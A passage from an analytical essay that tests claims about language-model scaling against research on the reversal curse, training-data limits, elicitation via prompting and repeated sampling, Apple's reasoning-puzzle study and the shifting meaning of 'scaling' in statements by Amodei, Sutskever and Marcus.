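A measure like this makes "the data were poor" a testable claim. Someone can sample the training text, estimate $Q$, and calculate how much lower the loss would have been with clean text. If the difference is tiny, poor quality is a weak explanation for a high loss. This estimate should be treated with some caution, because random noise added by researchers is much simpler than the spam and half-truths of the web. The formula also predicts loss rather than ability, and a corpus with a $Q$ of 1 could still contain no arithmetic.

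### Text without the right examples

Most people who learn that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often can't make this step. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each of which appeared in only one order. Then they asked about the facts in both orders. The largest model answered as follows:

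| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |

Given a description, the models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. This was true at all four sizes of GPT-3 that Berglund and colleagues tried, from 350 million parameters to 175 billion, a 500-fold range. The researchers also gave thirty paraphrases of each fact, included other facts in both orders so that the models could pick up the pattern, and in one experiment expanded the training set from about 3,000 examples to 40,000, but none of these changes worked.

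A model that has "A is B" in its prompt can easily infer "B is A", so the problem is in how training stores facts. Berglund and colleagues suggest that when a model learns to predict B after A, training adjusts what the model stores about A. Nothing in that step rewards the model for adding A to what it stores about B.

"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent's name, could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because outsiders don't know how often GPT-4's training text named the parent and child in each order.

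A defender of scaling can reply that the training text lacked the reversed sentences and that a bigger collection would include them. This is probably right for famous facts. But *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens. The paper attributes this to Zipf's law, under which a few items occur very often and most occur rarely. A fact that the web mentions only a few times may well appear in just one order.

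Their remedy was to train on every passage twice, once as written and once with the words reversed, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same total compute as ordinary models, these models did far better at reversal tasks. Changing what the model predicts during training can also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% on a reversal task for GLM, which has a different training objective, against 0% for Llama. A new fine-tuning method then raised Llama's score by about 70 points. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) also traces part of the problem to the next-token objective.

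### Whose point do the added examples prove?

The repairs show that the failure wasn't a permanent limit of this kind of model. They also show that increasing the model's size 500-fold was the wrong fix, since changing the data or the objective corrected the failure. A defender who blames missing examples has therefore identified a real cause, but has given up the claim that making the model larger would have been enough.

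Whether the critic is right depends on how widely a model generalizes from the added examples. Children need examples too, and needing to see a few reversed sentences before getting the idea doesn't count against them. If showing a model some facts in both orders taught it to reverse all the others, the missing data would have been a small gap, and a larger corpus might fill many such gaps by accident. Berglund and colleagues ran almost exactly this test by including other facts in both orders, and the models still failed to reverse the facts they had seen in only one.

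Newer work supports the same conclusion. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training objectives that reduce the reversal curse, using four sets of reversal tests. They found that a model can retrieve a fact in reverse only if training has explicitly made it predict the item it must now produce. Inside the models, they found little sign of a single stored fact that could be read in either direction. The evidence was more consistent with a separate entry for each direction.

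This favours the critic on the narrow question of whether these models infer "B is A" from "A is B" during training. It doesn't show that every new ability needs its own hand-made examples. Reversing text is an automatic procedure that works on facts nobody has looked at, so it's closer to the general methods Sutton recommends than to a hand-written list of celebrities' children. But somebody first had to notice the failure and work out which procedure would fix it. The larger the share of failures that need someone to do this, the less the strong version explains.

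*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) gives a reason to expect more of these failures. A model that adds three-digit binary numbers perfectly may still fail on four-digit ones, because nothing in its training determines what it does with longer numbers, and more three-digit sums would not change that. A defender who blames missing examples should therefore say which examples are missing and predict that adding them will let the model handle related cases it has not seen. If the model then handles only the added cases, its score on that test has improved, but the general claim about scaling has gained no support.

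### How much text is left

The argument that models need more data, unlike the argument that they need to be larger, is constrained by how much data exists. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated how much text a model would need to make the best use of its compute. Their estimates were 3.7 trillion tokens for a model as large as GPT-3, 21 trillion for one with a trillion parameters, and 216 trillion for one with ten trillion parameters, the size by which Gwern expected WinoGrande to be solved.

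Li and colleagues' pool of 240 trillion tokens comes from everything that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had collected before 2023. This raw text is full of duplicates and junk, though there seems to be enough of it for even the largest of these models. After filtering, their best dataset had 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the pool. That isn't an estimate of all the usable text in the world, since it leaves out private collections and everything written since, and a looser filter would keep more. But the amount of "available text" can vary sixtyfold depending on how good the text has to be, so a defender has to apply the same standard when discussing quantity and quality.

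AI Snake Oil, a blog by critics of inflated claims about AI, argued in 2024 that asking when companies will "run out" of data is the wrong question, because they can always get more at a higher price. Its deeper objection was that if models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training text, adding more text stops helping once that text includes every task it ever will. The objection depends mostly on that condition, which the reversal curse supports only for one kind of task.

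Developers can stretch a limited supply of text by repeating it, but each pass helps less than the last. The Chinchilla experiments didn't test this, since no run went through its data more than once. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studied training with limited unique text and found that additional unique text helps larger models more than smaller ones. In the Chinchilla formula, by contrast, the penalty for limited text is the same whatever the model's size. If the newer result holds at the largest scales, a shortage of fresh text will most hurt the largest models, which are the ones meant to show whether more scale fixes the failures.

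Synthetic text, written by models, is the other option. AI Snake Oil suggested that developers were using it to fill gaps, such as mathematics, code and less common languages, and that it could not replace human text in bulk. It made an exception for games like Go, where a program can generate unlimited games and the rules decide who won. The phi results are consistent with this, since their synthetic exercises brought large gains in programming and arithmetic, which have definite right answers. Filling gaps is still valuable, but developers have to know where the gaps are.

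The claim that a model "needed more data" is therefore easier to challenge than the claim that it "was too small". Anyone who says a ten-trillion-parameter model needed more data is calling for about 57 times as much text as Li and colleagues' filter kept, and can reasonably be asked where that text will come from.

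## Was the ability there but not brought out?

A model may never have learned to do a task if its training text lacked the necessary examples. Defenders of scaling can also say that the model did learn the task but the critic used a bad prompt, allowed too few attempts or tested the model before it had enough post-training. Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation.

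### A maxim about sampling

Sampling from a model means having it write an answer by picking each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. Gwern (2020) reminded GPT-3's users that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." When GPT-3 failed at a task, he wrote, "the failure was mine", because he could nearly always find a prompt and settings that worked.

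One of those settings is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so if it gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 55% and the right one 40%, it will be wrong every time. At a temperature of one, ten attempts have a 99% chance of including the right answer, though somebody still has to pick it out. According to a participant in the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, some of GPT-3's widely shared mistakes came from using zero temperature.

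Under Gwern's maxim, a model has an ability if any prompt brings it out. "There is a prompt with which the model solves this task" has the same form as "there are white ravens", so no number of failures can refute it. With GPT-3's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{47}$ possible prompts of only ten tokens. A critic who has tried a hundred has tested almost none of them, so every negative result is inconclusive.

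Showing that a model knows something also takes some care. Someone who tries many prompts and keeps the one that gives the right answer is using their own knowledge of the answer to choose the prompt. If ten prompts each produce a random guess on a question with four options, there is a 94% chance that at least one guess is correct.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, a critic, found another problem when he tested GPT-3 with an improved prompt. He published every example he ran. The prompt allowed GPT-3 to answer "Yo be real" to nonsense and "I don't know" when it had no answer. GPT-3 sometimes answered "Yo be real" to sensible questions, and "I don't know" to many quite easy ones. When Davis repeated some of the test without the "I don't know" option, GPT-3 answered those questions wrongly instead. A prompt that fixes one failure can therefore cause others, and a fair test should not use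 a different prompt for every question.

### How much compute is a better prompt worth?

Gwern's excuse is often right. The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues introduced in another 2022 paper. The prompt contains a few problems solved step by step, and the model then writes out its own steps for a new one. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model doesn't have to do the whole calculation at once.

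Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such techniques by asking how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. If a model trained with compute $C$ reaches some score with the technique, and a model without it needs compute $C'$ to reach the same score, then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

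Davidson and colleagues base their figure for chain of thought on Google's PaLM models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, chain of thought raised the 62-billion-parameter model's score by more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did. Google trained both models on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute differs only by the ratio of their parameters, $540/62 \approx 8.7$, which Davidson and colleagues round to 9. The extra reasoning steps can also increase the compute needed for each answer by up to ten times.

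Here are some of their other estimates:

| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | over 26 |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Two question-answering tests | about 2 |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematical word problems | over 26 |
| Training on human demonstrations and preferences | Following instructions | over 3,900 |
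| Training on human demonstrations and preferences | Many standard language tests | none |

The largest number is inflated because the test measured the same human preferences that the training optimized. All the estimates come from results that other researchers published, often because a technique had worked well. Davidson and colleagues also include tools such as calculators in their survey, but a calculator can supply an ability that the model lacks.

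The figure of 9 is probably too high as a general guide. Google trained the larger PaLM model on too little text for its size, so the extra parameters helped less than they should have. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, about five times the compute would have lowered the loss as much if text and parameters had grown together. Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate from models that were probably better trained, using eight mostly less mathematical tests. On seven, the gain was only 1.2 to 2. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one when neither used chain of thought, so the estimate was meaningless.

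A critic who tested the smaller PaLM model on arithmetic without chain of thought would have badly underestimated its ability. But if changing the prompt helps more than multiplying the compute by nine, size was not the main thing the model lacked. Because $C'$ becomes enormous when extra compute hardly improves a test score, a very high gain may even mean that compute hardly helps on that test. The best evidence that size matters is that chain of thought usually helps large models more than small ones.

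### One attempt or 256

A more direct way to look for hidden ability is to give a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem has an independent probability $p$ of success, the chance of solving it is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of solving the problem within ten attempts and a 99% chance within 256. Researchers don't know $p$, so they collect $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the collection would include at least one of them:

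$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 4 of 256 answers are correct, this gives about 15% for ten attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to study whether the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. These models write out long solutions before they answer. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and the training algorithm makes successful responses more probable.

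They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 competition problems from a set called Omni-MATH. They then tested it on 821 other problems from the set and on MATH500, a separate and easier test:

| | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
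| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training helps a great deal when the model gets one attempt per problem, but with 256 attempts the original model ends up slightly ahead. Suppose, for example, that the original model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time, while the trained one solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 54% and the original 2%. With 256 attempts, the trained model scores 60% and the original 99%.

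Yue and colleagues report this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that involve images. Of the 30 questions in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original model could solve 23. The trained model could solve 19, all of which the original could also solve. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved one that the original had not, but failed four that the original had solved. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but doesn't give them fundamentally new ones.

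Lucky guesses could have inflated the results when models were given many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of guessing the right answer at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On AIME, the original model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Programming answers must pass a set of tests, so guessing is very unlikely to work.

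Their claim that the original models consistently win at large $k$ is a little too strong. They tried six reinforcement learning algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B, and all six trained versions narrowly beat the original on MATH500 with 256 attempts. Three of the six also beat it on Omni-MATH, but the largest of those three leads was 0.6 percentage points, or about five problems, so these results are best read as ties. The longest run gives stronger evidence that training narrows what a model can solve, because it lost about 43 of the 821 problems.

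The original model's results strongly support the elicitation excuse. It solved only one in ten Omni-MATH problems on the first attempt, but more than two thirds within 256 attempts. The second figure overstates how useful the model is, because somebody still has to recognize the correct answer among the 256. The number of attempts also has to be realistic, since Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

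### Can post-training add new abilities?

Researchers at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement learning does add abilities if it runs for long enough. Longer training cannot be enough by itself, because the score for 256 attempts fell as Yue and colleagues trained for longer. When they collected 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8, the results for many attempts improved slightly, but the original model still scored higher. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually produce a model that beats the original.

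*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a method that improved the scores of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, both when they had one attempt at each problem and when they had 256. The method first uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the limit of what the model can solve. A teacher then provides guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning makes the new ways of reasoning more reliable.

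This is good evidence that post-training can extend a model's abilities, but the guidance comes from outside the model. The result is therefore compatible with Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model. Their distilled model beat the original at every number of attempts. If a model succeeds only after outside guidance, a defender can't cite the success as proof that the ability was already there.

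### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a result that seemed to show a hard limit on reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Length of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | At least $2^n-1$ moves |
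| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row with one empty space | At least $(n+1)^2-1$ moves |
| River Crossing | Take $n$ actors and their agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is present | 11 moves for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given arrangement | Depends on the arrangement |

"The Illusion of Thinking" collected 25 answers at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens for each. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, both kinds scored close to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help.

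Shojaee and colleagues also compared pass@k for reasoning and non-reasoning models with the same total token budget. They did about equally well on MATH500, as Yue and colleagues' results would suggest. But the reasoning models were ahead on AIME and on the medium puzzles, so extra attempts did not always make up for the lack of reasoning training.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were at fault. (He credits Claude Opus, a model made by Anthropic, with most of the writing.) His clearest point is that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' failures to solve these impossible versions, so those results are not evidence about reasoning.

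His point about output limits is weaker. He estimates that writing out one move takes about ten tokens. The last column below adds the chance of a perfect answer for an imaginary model that gets each move right 99% of the time:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
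| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost zero |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost zero |

A thirteen-disk solution takes more than 64,000 tokens, so no model could have listed all of it. But most models collapsed before nine disks, when they still had room for more than ten times as many moves as the solution needed. Lawsen first assumed that the models wrote out all the moves so far at every step, which would have used up the tokens at six or seven disks. Commenters pointed out that the models don't do this. In his corrected version, he says the models choose to stop early, and he cites one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Choosing to stop early would explain an abbreviated answer, but it wouldn't explain why a model made an illegal move.

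The last column suggests a different explanation. As with the ten-token sums earlier, a gradual rise in difficulty can look like a sudden collapse when one mistake spoils the whole answer. But this can't fully explain the results, because the mistakes were less regular than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which has a solution of only 11 moves. Neither an impossible puzzle nor a shortage of tokens can explain that failure. The critics themselves, Shojaee and colleagues, suspected a gap in the training data, with few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles on the web.

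Lawsen also reran Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, asking for a short program that would print the moves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this very accurately in under 5,000 tokens, although he admits he ran too few trials for a firm conclusion. The rerun removes the output limit but changes the task. Writing the program shows that a model knows the procedure, but Shojaee and colleagues had already given models the procedure and found that they still could not carry it out over hundreds of moves. A closer test would ask for the moves in short batches and restate the position of the disks each time. If the models then succeeded with ten disks, the length of the answer would have been the problem.

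### Setting a limit on the search

The elicitation excuse becomes testable once both sides agree, before the test, on the number of prompts, the attempts per prompt, the tokens per attempt and the tools allowed. They should choose the best prompt on practice questions and then score it on new ones, so that nobody can pick a prompt afterwards that scored well by luck.

A failure then has a definite meaning. If a model fails all of $n$ independent attempts at a problem, we can be 95% confident that its chance of success per attempt, with that prompt, is below

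$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 25 failures, the number of attempts Apple used at each size, the exact upper limit on the success rate is about 11%. For 256 failures it is 1.2%. Sampling has then shown that the ability is rare under the stated conditions, though it hasn't proved that the ability is absent. A 1% success rate may be useful to a programmer who can test every answer automatically, but it is almost useless to someone who can't tell which answer is right.

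These limits apply only to the prompts somebody tried. Fine-tuning on a few examples is a useful further check, because it depends less on finding the right wording. If a model can solve new problems of the same kind after training on twenty examples, it probably had most of the ability beforehand. To check that the model didn't learn the whole skill from the examples, researchers can use them to fine-tune a much smaller model that fails at the same task. If the small model also learns the task, the result is poor evidence of a hidden ability in the large one.

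If extensive fine-tuning makes no difference, as with GPT-3.5 on Lee and Lim's H-Test, it becomes much less plausible that the ability was there but not brought out. A defender could still say that the researchers fine-tuned the model badly, but should then specify a better procedure and accept the result of trying it.

### Applying the five questions

The excuse passes the first question, whether anyone can test it separately, only if there is a limit on effort. Background knowledge also supports it well. A model that has learned to predict text imitates bad answers as well as good ones, so we expect a poor prompt to produce poor work even from a model that could do better.

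On the other questions, the explanation that the ability was there but not brought out does best for mathematics. Gwern had warned about prompts and sampling years before Yue and colleagues ran their tests, although he set no limit on how many prompts and samples to try. More attempts or light training turned many failures into successes without making the model larger. Chain of thought helped most on problems with several steps, as we would expect, and much less on tests of general knowledge.

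For Apple's puzzles, the output-limit defence came after the results and predicted the wrong failures. If the limit had been the cause, the models should have solved Tower of Hanoi with up to about twelve disks and River Crossing with three pairs. Lawsen's program produced the right moves for 15 disks, but only because a computer, rather than the model, carried them out.

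## What counts as scaling once the method changes?

In 2020, scaling a language model mostly meant adding parameters. After Chinchilla, in 2022, it meant adding parameters and training text together. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, it has also meant more reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, the compute a model uses while it answers. People call all of this scaling, so "scaling works" in 2020 and "scaling works" in 2026 can sound like a single claim that has survived six years of tests.

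| When | What developers increased | How they measured the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Mainly parameters | Loss |
| 2022 | Parameters and training text, about equally | Loss |
| From late 2024 | Reinforcement learning after pretraining | Scores on problems with checkable answers |
| From late 2024 | Tokens or attempts per answer | Scores on the same kinds of problems |

Reinforcement learning brought a different kind of curve. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that other companies had found scores on mathematics contests to be log-linear in the length of this training, and that Anthropic saw the same on a wide variety of tasks. Log-linear means

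$$S = a + b\log_{10} C$$

where $S$ is the score in percent and $C$ the amount of training. Each tenfold increase in $C$ adds $b$ points. A model at 40% that gains 15 points per tenfold increase would reach 100% after four of them, so the line has to bend before then. The formula also belongs to one test with one way of marking it, whereas loss can be measured on any text. Patel remarked that there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning like the ones for pretraining.

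Some forecasters were already counting more than compute as scaling before o1 appeared. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms were worth another half. Over four years, the two combine to a factor of 10,000, of which compute itself contributes a factor of only 100. He then added gains from "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent. Researchers can measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new method needs to reach the old loss, but his sum includes no such unit for unhobbling, so it could make up for almost any shortfall in the other two. He did give a date, however, predicting a jump by 2027 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

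### The disappointing runs of 2024

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that the largest new training runs had fallen short. Amir Efrati and colleagues at *The Information* wrote that OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. In *An AI rumor you won't want to miss*, Marcus passed on a tweet about a second company and labelled it a rumour. All of these reports were weak evidence because they relied on second-hand impressions of models that outsiders couldn't test.

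OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that it was not a reasoning model and would not dominate the benchmarks. OpenAI's own figures compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a much cheaper model that had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
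| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row, so more pretraining was still helping, although the two models may also differ in data and post-training. But in mathematics the cheaper model was 50 points ahead of GPT-4.5. Anyone who had blamed GPT-4o's failures at mathematics on its size would have recommended a larger model, which was the less effective of the two available remedies.

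Whether GPT-4.5 counts as a failure depends on what people had predicted. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. On the GPT-3 curve, that should reduce the loss by about a tenth. A modest improvement is compatible with the weak version of the scaling claim. The model disappointed people who had hoped for more, but no one had published a forecast of the abilities that this reduction in loss would bring.

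OpenAI did not publish a loss curve with the model. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has since shown how its pretraining perplexity has improved over time, and has called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss. If companies published it regularly, outsiders could check the weak version without relying on rumours.

### Sutskever changes his mind

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, was one of the earliest believers in scale. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei recalled that almost the first thing Sutskever told him was "The models, they just want to learn."

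In November 2024 Sutskever told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. He said that "scaling the right thing" was what mattered. A month later, at the NeurIPS conference, he predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet. In another interview with Patel a year after that, he dated the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and said that the field had returned to an age of research, now with big computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

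Sutskever had left OpenAI to found a company with a different research plan, so he had an interest in saying this. Still, he conceded that a specific recipe, pretraining on human text, was running out. But "the right thing" to scale is as open-ended as "enough scale" until somebody identifies it, because people can wait to see whether the next method succeeds before deciding whether it was the right one.

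### The "shell game" charge

At a company event in November 2024, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said that "we are seeing the emergence of a new scaling law", based on test-time compute. Marcus called this a shell game. He wrote that there used to be one scaling law and now there were three, for pretraining, post-training and test-time compute. He thought the first was no longer really holding, and he expected the new ones to stop holding as well, since they too were only empirical generalizations.

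Marcus also argued that the meaning of "scaling" had changed. It once meant that developers who knew the amount of data and compute could predict almost exactly how well a model would do. By late 2024, he said, it meant only "I think it will get better", by some unknown amount, if developers kept adjusting something. This amounted to trying things to see what happened, without the predictability that had justified very expensive bets.

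The original law was weaker than this suggests. Developers could predict loss very precisely, but not abilities. Amodei told Patel this in 2023, comparing loss to the average weather and a particular ability to the weather on a particular day. So the strong version was not very precise to begin with. Nadella was also open about the change, calling the law new.

Marcus has a stronger case about what counts as a failed prediction. If executives had led investors to expect that larger pretraining runs would keep improving models at the old rate, and the runs didn't, then that expectation had failed, even if another method did well. Announcing a new law in the same month made the failure easy to overlook. Marcus also noticed that o1 improved on some problems and not others, and guessed that the method would work best in closed domains such as mathematics, where developers can generate plenty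 of reliable training problems. GPT-4.5's results fit that guess, as o3-mini beat it by the most in mathematics and trailed it on general exam questions.

### Amodei's seven factors

Amodei denies that anything has shifted. In the February 2026 interview, he told Patel that he still held the hypothesis he had set out in 2017 in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". On this view, clever techniques matter very little, and only a few things matter much. He listed seven:

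1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality and breadth of the data
4. the length of training
5. an objective that "can scale to the moon", such as predicting text or reaching a goal through reinforcement learning
6. and 7. two conditions, normalization and conditioning, that keep the calculations numerically stable.

He added that he hadn't seen very much that was "not in line with it".

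If the list really dates from 2017, then treating reinforcement learning as scaling was not an excuse that he invented after pretraining slowed. For years nobody outside a small circle could check. Amodei said in 2023 that he had never made the document public. The journalist Kevin Roose, in *The Essay That Started the AI Race*, has since published the first ten of its more than 25 pages. In one passage Amodei compares building an intelligent system to making a snowflake. Nobody can assemble one from bits of ice, he wrote, but anyone can set up the right conditions and wait. His conditions there can be compared with the two lists he later gave in interviews:

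| Factor | Snowflake passage (2017) | 2023 interview | 2026 interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quantity of data | Yes, as "quantity of experience" | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of data | No | Yes | Yes, with breadth |
| Training objective | Yes | Yes, including reinforcement learning | Yes, including reinforcement learning |
| Length of training | Only as waiting long enough | No | Yes |
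| Architecture suited to the data | Perhaps, as "shape" | Yes, as "symmetries" | No |
| Numerical stability | Yes, as "normalization" | Yes | Yes, as two factors |

In 2023 Amodei had forgotten one of the seven factors, and said there could just as well have been nine or five. The list was never quite fixed, but its core is old and included the training objective from the start. Elsewhere in the document he wrote of shaping a mass of computing capacity through "interactions with a rich environment", which describes reinforcement learning better than it describes predicting web text. The shell-game charge therefore fails against him on this point, though it may succeed against people who talked only about parameters in 2020. Test-time compute fits the list less well, because the factors describe how to train a model and none of the three versions mentions compute used for each answer.

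### What would the hypothesis rule out?

In 2023 Patel asked Amodei how he would explain scaling levelling off before models reached human level. Amodei thought this unlikely, but he offered several explanations. The data might run out, the available compute might not be enough, or the architecture might be wrong. If a much larger 2024 model turned out no better and no change of architecture helped, he would blame the training objective. High-level programming might depend on a few rare tokens, and training on next-word prediction would give these too little weight relative to everything else on the page. The remedy would then be some kind of reinforcement learning.

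That last answer is among the strongest defences in the debate. Amodei gave it a year before o1 and specified a mechanism, a type of task and a remedy. Reinforcement learning then brought large gains in programming and mathematics, so the adjustment was progressive in Lakatos's terms.

But every explanation Amodei offered corresponds to one of his factors, so the hypothesis would not have been refuted even if all of them had been true. He told Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), that critics had found a new obstacle at every stage, and that each time developers had either got around it by other means or found that "scaling just is the way around". Only the second outcome supports the claim that scale is what matters. He also said that if $100 billion computing clusters weren't enough, developers would need either still more scale or a more efficient method.

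The longer list of factors also makes the search larger. A laboratory that varies only compute can test ten levels in ten runs, but seven factors at ten levels each give ten million combinations, too many to test exhaustively. The claim that some combination produces general intelligence covers more possibilities than the claim that parameters alone will do it. That makes it more likely to be true, but it makes each failed run weaker evidence against it. Any new model will have more of some factor than its predecessor had and less of some factor than it could have had, so defenders of scaling can always credit an improvement to the increase and blame a failure on the shortfall.

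Amodei's claim that cleverness matters little looks more restrictive, because a clever invention that mattered a great deal would contradict it. In 2023 Patel suggested the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. When Amodei wrote the document, the leading language models were LSTMs, an older kind of network, and scaling those up would not have produced Claude 2. Amodei replied that LSTMs have trouble using text from far back, which keeps them from making good use of compute, and that the transformer removed this obstacle. By that reasoning no invention could count as cleverness, because any that succeeds must have removed some obstacle.

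There is a way to make this testable. Suppose the loss of both architectures follows a power law of compute, with an exponent of 0.040 for the old one and 0.048 for the new, and the two curves meet at one unit of compute. For equal loss,

$$C_{\text{old}} = C_{\text{new}}^{\,0.048/0.040} = C_{\text{new}}^{\,1.2}$$

At a million units, the old architecture needs about 16 times as much compute as the new one, and at a trillion units, about 250 times as much. Unless a believer says in advance how large a multiple would show that cleverness matters, the claim that it "doesn't matter very much" is compatible with either figure.

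Amodei's forecasts are much easier to refute than his hypothesis. He told Patel in 2026 that he was 90% confident of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and that models would handle programming from start to finish in one or two. Apart from wars and other disruptions, his doubts were mostly about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. In his account, failure would mean that models mastered everything a program can check but only part of the rest. An observer in 2035 could recognize that outcome, and it would refute the forecast. Someone could still defend the hypothesis by saying that nobody had found a scalable objective for novels.

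### Is the wrong thing being scaled?

Believers in scale often cite Sutton's "bitter lesson", and Amodei calls it basically the same hypothesis as his own. But Sutton doubts that language models are the right thing to scale. Patel, who had interviewed Sutton in 2025, put a version of his objection to Amodei, warning that the paraphrase might not match Sutton's view. In Patel's version, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and purpose-built practice environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser, so if developers have to train each skill this way, the models lack that core and more scale will not supply it.

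Amodei replied by comparing reinforcement learning to the early GPT models. GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, didn't generalize well to other text, but GPT-2 did after training on a broad sample of web pages. Amodei recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, roughly as a statistician would fit a line, though nobody had trained it to do this. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as it spreads from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks. On this account, the training environments are meant to produce general skill, much as the web pages were.

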